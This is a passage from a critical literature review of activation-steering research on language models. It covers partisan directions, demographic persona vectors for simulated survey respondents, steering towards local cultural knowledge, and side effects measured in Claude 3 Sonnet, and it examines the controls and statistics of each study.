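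That conclusion conflicts with her first paper, in which steering along the whole partisan direction did change what the chat model wrote. Weaker steering could explain the difference. At the highest coefficient, steering with the anti-Biden feature shifted the projection on the partisan direction by 1.46, while steering along the full direction shifted it by 12. Even the smaller shift is several times the 0.17 gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. The chat model may need stronger steering than the base model.

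The features may also have been inactive simply because of how the prompts were formatted. If the prompts to the chat model used the usual chat formatting, the last token was always the same formatting marker, and features that respond to particular topics might be inactive at that token whatever the prompt was about.

### What a random direction would show

Neither paper reports steering with a random direction, a control that matters because steering far enough in any direction can change a model's output. The "control condition" in *The Neutral Mask* is the full partisan direction itself. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering vector with random vectors of the same length and repeats the comparison for five random draws.

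Comparisons with random directions have given mixed results. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which adjusts the steering strength to the context, random directions were competitive with learned ones on six of 11 tasks. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying they did not know an answer. This raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had been getting wrong with low confidence. Random directions with the same effect on neutral text raised it by only 1 to 9 points.

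Steering in a random direction is unlikely to produce left-wing text with one sign and right-wing text with the other across many prompts, so the stance reversals are probably a real effect of the partisan direction, although nobody has counted them. It is less clear that partisan steering causes the invented quotations. One ablated completion, on the Supreme Court, was written as an opinion article with a made-up byline for the legal scholar Jonathan Turley, including a date and time. The model can evidently invent sources without being steered towards either party. To show that partisan steering causes fabrication, Tam would need to count invented attributions with no steering and with random steering as well.

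### From authors to users

*The Amplifying Mirror* is named for the claim that a language model infers a user's politics and reflects them back, but its experiments do not test that claim. The probe learned to identify the party of a tweet's author, and Tam, rather than a user's messages, shifted the model's activations along the direction. The sycophancy audit described earlier supports the claim as it applies to answers, but it did not examine activations.

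Testing the claim would require conversations in which users reveal their politics. A researcher could measure whether the activations move along the partisan direction when users do this, and then whether ablating that direction makes the answers to Democrats and Republicans more alike. The result might also depend on the model. Tam studied only Llama 3.1 8B and notes that larger or newer models may spread the same information over several layers or be harder to steer this way.

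## Demographic vectors for simulated survey respondents

Before Tam's work on party, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations, then steered the chatbot to answer as if the user had different traits. More recent work steers the traits of the person the model plays, to make a set of simulated people answer a survey more like a real population.

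### Changing the model's picture of its user

Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat 13B. They lacked real conversations labelled with the users' demographics, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write about 13,900 conversations with users of a given age group, gender, education or class. To read an attribute, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a probe on the activation at its last token. At the best layers, these probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of the validation conversations correctly.

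For steering, the researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's own message and added the probe weights at layers 20 to 29. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated pairs of answers steered towards contrasting users. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the attribute. The first set of probes predicted the attributes slightly better, but when the researchers steered with them at the same strength, GPT-4 matched only 80 to 93 per cent of pairs. Kim and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads that predicted best were not the best for steering.

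Steering also made some answers false. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. Users have no way of noticing such a change, so Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the probes' readings and lets users correct them. They tested it with 19 people.

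### From character traits to demographic groups

*Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to simulate survey respondents. Its method, PSII, builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025 to control character traits such as "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vector technique automatically turns a written description of a trait into a steering vector by taking a difference of means. Researchers can also use the projection onto the vector to monitor the trait.

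The textbook describes later work that extended the technique to the "Big Five" personality dimensions, making a vector for each pole of each dimension, and found that the vectors could be combined. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) applied the same kind of extraction to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. PSII relies heavily on combining vectors, because it gives each simulated person a vector for each of several demographic attributes.

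### Do different personas become alike inside the model?

Wang and colleagues first examine why persona prompts produce such uniform answers. They gave a model 500 personas, asked each the same survey question about corruption, and recorded the activations at the final token. These lay close together in the lower layers, spread out in the middle layers and contracted again in the upper ones. The researchers call this contraction "diversity collapse" and argue that the layers gradually smooth away the identity in the prompt. They found the pattern in all four models they tested.

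However, the contraction could be a result of the uniform answers instead of their cause. The upper layers prepare the next token, which for every simulated respondent is a number from the same short list. If most respondents are going to give the same number, their activations should converge.

Close activations also do not show that the model has lost the personas' identities, because a probe can separate groups that lie near one another. In Chen and colleagues' chatbot, probes for user attributes generally became more accurate at deeper layers. This is only indirect evidence, because those probes read attributes of the user, not of a persona, and were applied after a sentence that asked for the attribute. A direct test would be to train probes to read each persona's gender or religion from the upper layers.

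With PSII, the activations stay spread out in the upper layers. This is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because adding different vectors and random noise to the activations would spread them out even if the diagnosis were wrong.

### Building a simulated respondent

Wang and colleagues made vectors for 13 attributes, including gender, education, income, social class and religion. For each attribute, GPT-4o wrote 40 related survey questions. It also wrote five persona instructions for each value of the attribute, such as "low income". The model under study answered the questions in these roles, giving up to 200 answers per value. The vector for value $j$ of attribute $k$ is

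$$d_{k,j} = \bar{h}_{k,j} - \bar{h}_{k}$$

where $\bar{h}_{k,j}$ is the average activation over the answers given in that role and $\bar{h}_k$ is the average over the answers for all values of the attribute. This is a form of mean-centring, so no group needs an opposite.

To simulate a respondent, the researchers look up that person's 13 values and add the matching vectors, each at a layer chosen for its attribute. For example, they add religion and immigration status in the middle layers, and gender, education and class in the upper ones. At the chosen layer, the activation at token $t$ becomes

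$$h_t' = h_t + d_{k,j} + \epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. They add the vector at every token of the prompt and of the answer. The noise is there to make people with the same demographics answer differently.

Wang and colleagues describe the noise as small, but for Llama 3.1 8B they set $\sigma$ to 0.07. Sadeghi and Becker measured a variance of about 0.01 per dimension in that model's activations, or a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise from a single injection is therefore not much smaller than the ordinary variation between texts, although the two experiments used different layers.

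They also trained "value vectors" for English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and Russian. Adding one of these vectors at the last layer makes the model better at predicting web text in that language. For each simulated person, they picked one of the five languages at random, translated the prompt into it and added its vector. The real respondent may not speak that language, so a simulated Chilean may answer in Russian. This can add variety, but it seems unlikely to represent the person's own culture.

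Finally, PSII keeps an ordinary persona prompt, a long profile compiled from the respondent's survey record. The 13 attributes do not include age or country, so the model gets these important facts only from the profile.

### Comparing the spread of answers

The test used 259 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Wang and colleagues drew 100 of its 97,220 respondents at random, simulated each of them, and compared the share of simulated people who chose each option with the share of real people. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

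$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the share in the simulation. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. An invented question with three options shows how it behaves.

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Simulation close to the real shares | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.02 |
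| Simulation with nearly uniform answers | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.56 |
| Options picked at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.07 |

The third row works out as

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.08} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.02} = -0.294 + 0.397 + 0.461 \approx 0.56$$

Most of the KL divergence comes from options that real people choose fairly often but the simulation almost never picks. A simulation that picks answers at random scores much better than one that gives nearly everyone the most popular answer. Chat models tend to do the latter, so almost any source of variety can lower their divergence.

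If no simulated person chooses an option that real people chose, the divergence is infinite. Researchers have to replace the zero with a small number, and the score depends on which number they pick. This may be why *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.8 for Llama 3.1 8B without a persona on the same survey, while Wang and colleagues report 1.29. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

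### How PSII scored

The table gives the KL divergence averaged over all 259 questions.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| No persona, more random sampling | 1.16 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Persona prompt | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Persona vectors | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Persona prompt expanded into a life story | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
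| PSII | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

PSII had the lowest divergence in all four models, and in two of them its divergence was roughly half that of the persona prompt. Steering without PSII's other components reduced divergence much less. Persona vectors, which Wang and colleagues adapted to demographic groups, were about as good as a persona prompt in the smaller Qwen model and worse in the other three.

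SimVBG, the strongest competitor, expands the profile into a life story and has the model work out an answer from the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour in turn. It uses no steering, yet in every model it achieved more than half of PSII's improvement over having no persona. A more elaborate persona prompt can therefore bring out much of what a short one misses.

Of the four question categories, PSII did worst on political questions, where its divergence was between 0.75 and 1.25. On these questions, just asking Mistral to be as diverse as possible gave a lower divergence than PSII, 1.19 against 1.25.

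Wang and colleagues did not compare PSII with random answers, but their other results allow an estimate. Their second measure is based on normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the options. On the 12 questions about economics and technology, real people's entropy exceeded that of the larger Qwen model without a persona by 0.887. Real people's entropy must therefore have been at least 0.887. For a question with $K$ options and human entropy $H$, the KL divergence of random answers is

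$$(1 - H)\ln K$$

which comes to at most $0.113 \times 2.303 = 0.26$ with ten options, the most that any of these questions has. PSII scored between 0.29 and 0.48 on the same questions. If Wang and colleagues computed the divergence as defined above, with natural logarithms, picking options at random would have beaten PSII on these 12 questions in all four models.

Averaging also makes the variety of simulated answers look closer to that of real answers than it is. For Llama, the entropy gap between simulated and real answers is 0.004 overall but between 0.016 and 0.060 in each of the four categories. The overall gap is smaller because too much variety on some questions cancelled out too little on others.

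### Vectors, noise or prompt

To find out which components matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time. (They call this an ablation study, but it does not involve removing a direction from the activations.)

| Removed from PSII | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Demographic vectors | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
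| Noise | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Persona prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Language vectors | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Removing the demographic vectors worsens the results most, so the researchers conclude that these vectors are the most important component. But they define the noise as part of the step that adds the vectors, and they do not state whether they kept the noise when they removed the vectors. In all four models, the answers varied less without the vectors than without the noise, which would make sense if removing the vectors also removed the noise.

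In that case, the row without vectors shows the loss of both the vectors and the noise. For the smaller Qwen model, adding the vectors alone would lower the divergence from 0.97 to 0.72, and adding the noise would lower it to 0.48, so each would account for about half of the gain. In the other three models, the noise would account for 62 to 76 per cent of the gain, so the random part of PSII would matter more in those models than the part that represents identity.

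But the noise cannot explain everything. When Wang and colleagues assigned the attributes to random layers of the smaller Qwen model, the divergence rose to 1.05 in one trial and 1.41 in another. In the first trial, the answers were still nearly as varied as real people's, so variety alone was not enough for a good score.

The row without the persona prompt is the most surprising. Removing the prompt hardly changed the smaller Qwen model's score, even though the simulation then had no information about anyone's age or country. Answers to the World Values Survey differ greatly between countries, so the model's score probably doesn't come from representing the respondents accurately. Removing the prompt lowered the score more in Llama.

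A better control would swap the vectors among the simulated people, so that each person received someone else's, while the noise and the overall mix of vectors stayed the same. If the divergence did not rise, the vectors would be helping only by adding variety.

### Layers chosen with the survey's own answers

For each attribute, Wang and colleagues tried all 28 layers of the smaller Qwen model and kept the one that gave the lowest KL divergence from the human answers. They do not describe using a separate set of questions for this choice, so it favours PSII in the final comparison. The results with random layers show that the choice of layer matters a great deal.

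Further checks reduce this concern but don't remove it. Moving every vector two layers down left the divergence at 0.49, and moving them two layers up raised it to 0.55, so the result does not depend on the exact layers. Four new samples of 100 respondents gave divergences between 0.44 and 0.51. The researchers also used layers at the same relative depths in the other three models, and PSII still did better than the alternatives. But every test used the same 259 questions, so the layers may suit this survey in particular.

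### Right totals from the wrong people

PSII is meant to represent social groups, but Wang and colleagues break the scores down only by topic, not by demographic group. With 100 respondents from around the world, most groups would have been too small to compare anyway.

A simulation can match the whole population without matching each group. Suppose a population is half women and half men, and 70 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men agree with a statement. A simulation that reverses these percentages is wrong about both groups, but half of its population still agrees, as in reality, so its KL divergence is zero. More generally, shuffling the answers to each question among the simulated people would not change the score.

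Jang and colleagues used prompting to simulate Korean citizens, and the average error was at least 21 percentage points in every demographic group.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared individual respondents instead of totals. For each real respondent in two American surveys, they found the simulated respondent with the same demographics whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They scaled the distance between the two so that a second sample of real people would score 1 and worse matches would score higher. On the World Values Survey, six prompted models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Simulated respondents did better, at 1.16, when each answer was drawn independently in proportion to how often real people gave it, even though this method doesn't give a respondent consistent views.

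They did not test steering, but one of their results is relevant to PSII's noise. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changed the score by no more than 0.033 in any model and produced more simulated people unlike any real respondent. PSII draws new noise at every token, so the noise does not give a simulated person stable views. It may push someone towards trusting the police on one question and away from trusting the courts on the next. This can widen the spread of answers to each question, but it cannot reproduce how one person's opinions are related.

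Another test is whether a model can predict each respondent's own answers. Cao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on PSII, ran this test using eight demographic attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona prompt made the simulated population more realistic, lowering the KL divergence from 14.8 to 9.6, but the share of individual answers the model predicted correctly barely changed, from 37.9 per cent without the persona to 37.4 per cent with it.

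Cao and colleagues then used real survey answers to train a small add-on to the model's weights for each demographic value, and combined the add-ons to match each person. This raised accuracy to 48.4 per cent and lowered the divergence to 4.9. But a single add-on trained on everyone's answers reached 48.1 per cent, so nearly all the gain in accuracy came from learning how people in general answer the survey. The comparison did not include PSII.

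### Stereotypes in the vectors

PSII's vectors come from role-play, so they reflect the model's idea of a group and contain no data about its members. Wang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o encourage stereotypes by asking for personas with the "typical attitudes" of each group, and for questions that would bring out attitudes and potential biases related to the attribute. Their example low-income persona works two minimum-wage jobs and is sceptical of large corporations.

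The average over such answers is likely to exaggerate what sets a group apart, because it leaves out members who do not fit the type. Williams and colleagues found that persona prompts often reduced a group's answers to a single stereotypical response. They used a different model, but PSII makes its vectors from persona prompts of this kind. The noise does not correct for such exaggeration, because its mean is zero and it spreads the answers around the centre set by the vectors.

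Wang and colleagues recognise the risk, so they read the generated descriptions and removed those with explicit stereotypes or offensive language. This catches crude cases, but descriptions that are reasonable individually can still form a stereotype together if all the poor people in them distrust business. They also rebuilt the vectors with other random seeds and with GPT-5-mini, and the KL divergence stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. The method is therefore repeatable, but models trained on similar text may well share stereotypes.

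The same problem affects other work with demographic vectors. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users from their study partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses gender and race vectors to check whether a model's decisions depend on those attributes. It builds the gender vectors from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes, and the race vectors from texts in two American dialects. If steering with one of these vectors changes a decision, the model may be responding to the stereotype or the dialect rather than to gender or race.

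Steering can also be used to reduce stereotyping. *Dialz* (2025), which presents a steering toolkit, used vectors made from examples of stereotypes to push Mistral 7B away from them. On 150 prompts designed to draw out stereotypes about race, gender and religion, GPT-4o rated the steered answers as less stereotypical than answers to a prompt that asked for fairness. But those vectors were made to reduce stereotyping in general, whereas PSII has to make groups differ by the right amount. A test of that would compare the gap between, say, rich and poor survey respondents with the gap between their simulated counterparts, using far more than 100 people.

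## Steering towards local cultural knowledge that a model does not show by default

Many questions about everyday life in a country have a right answer, so a model's responses are easier to check than those of a simulated respondent, which must be compared with survey data. A model can have the local answer but not give it when asked in the local language. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When the question also mentioned Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour of pumpkins there.

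Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how often models have local cultural knowledge that they don't show by default, and tried to correct this with steering. Their experiment tests more directly than the political ones whether a model can have knowledge it doesn't use, because slightly changing the prompt independently shows that the knowledge is there.

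### The gap between explicit and implicit localisation

The researchers compiled about 12,000 questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two options, one American and one from another country. One asks whether the user most likely lives in Istanbul or Chicago. Another asks whether the most common local alcoholic drink is rakı or whiskey.

They asked the questions in English and in the country's language, with and without an opening statement such as "I live in Turkey". Explicit localisation means giving the local answer when the prompt names the country. Implicit localisation means giving it when only the language points there. The gap between them is

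$$\text{gap} = P(y_{\text{en}} \mid c + q_{\text{en}}) - P(y_{\text{loc}} \mid q_{\text{loc}})$$

where $c$ is the statement, $q$ is the question and $y$ is the local answer, with subscripts for English and the local language.

The gap was above 10 percentage points in most of the seven models. It was 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 20 in the 70B version, and 35 points in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 22 in Gemma 2 27B. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya 8B, although its developers designed that model to be multilingual.

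The two terms in the formula differ in language as well as in context, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will have a large gap regardless of what it knows about Bangladesh. Refusals also affect the gap. Without the statement, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions and 32 per cent of the name questions. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable and isn't evidence of an American viewpoint.

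When prompted in English with no context, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only 60 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent when the prompt mentioned the United States. Its low implicit scores on these questions therefore look more like uncertainty about where the user lives than an assumption that the user is American.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that putting a single local word before the question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, sharply reduced the gap in all the models and languages they tested.

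### Where the context takes effect

The researchers used activation patching to find the layers involved. This method copies an activation from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

In one example, the target prompt asks in English which name is common here, (1) George or (2) Sergey, and the model picks George. The source prompt is the Russian translation, with the options labelled A and B. The researchers save the activation at the source prompt's last token after a given layer. They put it in place of the target's activation at the same layer and let the target run continue. The answer then shows what the patch carried over:

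- "1" means that the patch had no effect.
- "B" means that the patch carried over the finished answer, label included.
- "2" means that the patch carried over the choice of Sergey, and the model then found the matching label in the target prompt.

Patching at early layers had little effect, because later layers could still use the rest of the target prompt and overwrite the change. Patching at late layers made the model repeat the source prompt's letter. Patching between roughly layers 23 and 30 made answers of the third kind much more likely. This effect appeared at the same layers, and was stronger, when both prompts were in the local language and only the source prompt stated where the user lived.

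Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that both kinds of context work through the same mechanism. But if the options came in the same order in both prompts, the patch may have carried over only the answer's position and nothing about Russia. Reversing the order in one prompt would distinguish these explanations.

### Replacing the statement with a vector

The steering vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations for questions with the statement and for the same questions without it. The researchers added it at a single layer to every token the model generated, trying coefficients from −2 to 2. Steering worked from about layer 19 to about layer 28, a range that overlaps with the patching result. Subtracting the vector made the answers more American.

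The table shows the percentage of local answers when the researchers built the vector from questions in the country's language. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Country | No context | Vector | Statement | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 | 60% |
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 | 25% |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 | 63% |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 | 40% |
| United States | 60 | 74 | 90 | 49% |

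On average, the vector had a little under half the effect of the statement. This figure probably overstates how well steering works, because the researchers picked the best layer and coefficient for each country and do not mention using separate questions to make that choice.

A vector built and tuned only on the name questions is a fairer test. It raised the share of local answers from 43 to 67 per cent on questions about cities, from 56 to 64 per cent on questions about food, traditions and laws, and only from 75 to 77 per cent on CulturalBench, an existing benchmark. So the direction carries over from names to some other subjects, but not equally well to all.

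Language vectors work less well than vectors for a stated country. Veselovsky and colleagues made language vectors by subtracting the activations for English questions from those for their translations, but steering with them raised local answers by only about 7 points. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steers several multilingual chat models with language vectors on a test of cultural knowledge. The best gain for any single region was 1.5 points, and some settings lowered accuracy.

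### A vector averaged over other cultures

The vectors for different countries might share a component that makes the model give answers local to wherever the question's language comes from. To test this, the researchers averaged the vectors of four countries and used the result to steer answers for the fifth. In the two-option test, the model gave local answers 67 per cent of the time on average with this "universal" vector, compared with 59 per cent with no context, 73 per cent with the country's own vector and 89 per cent with the statement.

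With only two options, a vector that represented only "not American" could work just as well for four of the five countries. For the United States, the researchers got the best result by subtracting the averaged vector, which suggests that this was part of the effect.

They therefore ran another test with five options, one from each country, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

| Country | No context | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Statement |
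|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42 | 54 | 72 | 86 |
| France | 23 | 29 | 31 | 86 |
| Russia | 29 | 57 | 54 | 91 |
| Turkey | 29 | 44 | 53 | 84 |
| United States | 22 | 37 | 60 | 85 |

The averaged vector helped in every country. For the United States it now worked with a positive coefficient, so it must do more than steer away from American answers. It recovered a little over a quarter of the improvement that the statement produced, compared with 43 per cent for the country's own vector. Neither vector helped much for France.

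This is the paper's most informative result for diagnosis. The average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and American vectors contains no information about Turkey except what Turkey has in common with those countries, such as Muslim names. When adding this average produces more Turkish answers, most of the information about Turkey must come from the model and the language of the question. The evidence covers only one model and five countries, and Veselovsky and colleagues call it preliminary.

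### A weak default

The statement did better than the country's own vector everywhere in both tests, so these results don't show steering working where prompting fails. The researchers also built that vector from prompts containing the statement. Gemma has the local knowledge, and one sentence is enough to bring it out. But the model lacks a strong tendency to infer the country from the language when nothing else in the prompt indicates it.

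It is less clear whether training suppressed that tendency or never produced it. Veselovsky and colleagues steered only a chat model, and a base model trained mostly on English text might have the same weakness.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of training. It applies the same steering method to models that were trained further to make their representations more similar across languages. This training helps general knowledge carry over between languages but can erase local differences. Steering at a middle layer raised accuracy on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, from 46.9 to 48.1 per cent, and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points. The paper concludes that the training had suppressed at least some of the local knowledge without erasing it. A gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence for this, and it doesn't show how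 much of the lost knowledge remains in the models.

### Features for 22 countries

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether models localise poorly because they lack the knowledge or because they have it but it isn't elicited. They used 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries. Roughly half came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to describe lesser-known customs and leave out the country's name.

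The researchers ran the statements through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. They kept the features with the highest mutual information with the country, meaning those whose activity most reduces uncertainty about which country a statement describes. A breakfast feature that is equally active for every country has a mutual information of zero. The steering vector for a country is

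$$v = \sum_{i \in S} (\bar{z}_i - \bar{z}_i^{\text{others}})\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\bar{z}_i$ is its average activation on statements about the country, and $\bar{z}_i^{\text{others}}$ is the average over the other countries. In the most successful set-up, with Gemma 2 9B, Khanuja and colleagues added a vector of this kind at every layer.

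Automatic descriptions of the features give some idea of what the vectors contain. In Gemma 2 9B, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. The features most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations, so they are unlikely to help the model write a recipe or a bedtime story.

The models then responded to the open-ended prompts from the earlier study, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. Some prompts included "I am from Thailand" or the equivalent for another country. Two language models compared pairs of texts for cultural faithfulness and for how rare their cultural references were. If the two disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

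In Gemma 2 9B, steering alone beat the statement alone on faithfulness in 48 per cent of comparisons and lost in 24 per cent. On rarity, it won 53 per cent and lost 17 per cent. Steering combined with the statement won 55 per cent on faithfulness and 59 per cent on rarity. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the models contain knowledge of less common customs that better elicitation can bring out, though this varies by culture.

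This goes further than the multiple-choice tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, where steering never did as well as the statement. But Khanuja and colleagues chose each country's coefficient by a rule that favours steering. They tried four values and took the smallest at which the steered text scored higher for cultural content than the text written with the statement, and fluency was at least 5 out of 10. They do not mention using separate prompts for this choice, so the comparison between steering alone and the statement partly repeats the test that selected the coefficient. The results for steering combined with the statement are less affected by this problem.

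The prompt used for comparison was also weak. Someone who says "I am from Thailand" and asks for a description of a sunset may not want a Thai sunset. A prompt that asked for little-known Thai customs might have produced the same material. The results show that steering can add to what a minimal prompt produces, but not that it reaches knowledge no prompt can.

### Where steering did not help

For each country, the judges compared 25 pairs of texts from Gemma 2 9B. The table shows wins and losses on faithfulness against the statement alone, excluding ties.

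| Country | Steering alone | Steering with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5 wins, 11 losses | 13 wins, 5 losses |
| Israel | 5 wins, 10 losses | 9 wins, 6 losses |
| Russia | 10 wins, 10 losses | 11 wins, 8 losses |

By contrast, steering alone won 19 comparisons and lost 3 for Thailand. It won 10 and lost 6 for the United States, where the unsteered text was already fairly American.

Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vectors for Egypt, Israel and Russia contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country clearly enough, so the input must also name the country. The samples are small. If steering and the statement were equally good, a split at least as uneven as Egypt's would occur by chance about one time in five.

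The features offer some support for this explanation. One of the strongest features for Egypt, which responds to Islam and its cultural context, is also among the strongest for Turkey. A vector built from such features could lead the model to write about the wider region, and naming Egypt would then correct this. Yamamoto (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap between individual units of the network, as suppressing the units that supported one culture also affected knowledge of related cultures.

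### Accuracy and stereotypes

Regional vectors can produce false answers. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered Gemma with the Turkish vector and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which it correctly placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When they asked for a local dish, it gave a recipe for a Syrian dip. With the Bangladeshi vector, it gave a classical dance from southern India, and with the Russian vector, it gave a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. The French and American examples were correct.

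The multiple-choice tests could not detect this kind of error. Even the five-option version had no answers from Syria, Ukraine or India, so a vector that pointed roughly towards the Middle East would still have led the model to the Turkish answer. A model could therefore score well on those tests while distinguishing poorly between the cultures of neighbouring countries.

Veselovsky and colleagues also checked whether the free text was stereotyped. Gemma responded to 24 open-ended prompts, and GPT-4o compared the texts written with the statement to those written with steering. The scores appear to be the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked each kind of text.

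| Language | More stereotyped: statement | More stereotyped: steering | More faithful: statement | More faithful: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.456 |
| Russian | 0.158 | 0.089 | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| French | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.306 |
| English | 0.403 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.164 |
| Turkish | 0.222 | 0.103 | 0.267 | 0.200 |

Steering did better on stereotypes in every language except French, and on faithfulness in every language except Turkish. But the reported margins of error overlap in every comparison except stereotypes in English and faithfulness in Bengali.

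A low stereotype score can also mean that a text contains little about the culture. Text generated with neither the statement nor steering had the lowest stereotype scores, 0.011 or less in every language, but was generally judged less faithful.

The statement also made Gemma's responses to the same prompt more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.33 to 0.37, while steering raised it only to 0.34. Veselovsky and colleagues think steering narrows the text less because it acts at one late layer and only on newly generated tokens, whereas the statement affects the whole computation.

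*YaPO* (2026) trains sparse steering vectors for cultural tasks. It concludes that vectors made by averaging may be good enough for short answers but harm longer text, where they constrain the model too much and widen the gap between explicit and implicit localisation.

Khanuja and colleagues did not measure stereotypes, and some of their highly rated examples look stereotyped. When the model was asked to review an imaginary gadget, telling it that the user was from India produced a tea maker. Steering it instead produced a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma, and doing both produced a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna. The judges scored these reviews 7, 7 and 8 out of 10 for faithfulness. For rarity, they gave both steered reviews a 6 and the tea maker a 2.

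The judges rated how obscure a reference seemed and had no source to check it against, so an invented ritual could receive a high rarity score. Neither team asked people from the countries concerned to read the texts, and neither had an external standard for free text like the survey answers that Wang and colleagues used to test demographic vectors.

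## What else changes when a model is steered

Steering has had side effects in several experiments. Kim and colleagues' essays became incoherent at high coefficients, and Tam's partisan completions contained invented quotations. The researchers noticed these problems because they were reading the affected text. They would need separate tests to find out whether steering on abortion also changed a model's views on immigration or its ability to do arithmetic.

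### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first detailed test of this kind for social and political views. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2024. Anthropic could steer the model because the company had developed it.

The company's researchers already had a sparse autoencoder for this model, with millions of features. They chose 29 features on subjects such as ageism, gender roles, left-wing politics and opposition to abortion. They turned each one up or down with a steering factor between −20 and 20, both while the model processed the question and while it generated the answer.

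Durmus and colleagues (2024) first looked for the range of steering strengths in which the model still worked properly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The range was about the same for all 29 features, and similar on a test of biomedical questions. In an example from their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, the model had to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question". With a gender-bias feature at 5, it used "she" and commented on women in nursing. At 12, outside that range, it ignored the sentence and rambled about men in primary teaching.

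Within the safe range, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the model's stance on abortion and immigration. The table shows the change, in percentage points, as they raised each feature from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +22 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
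| Immigrants taking jobs | not reported | +4 |

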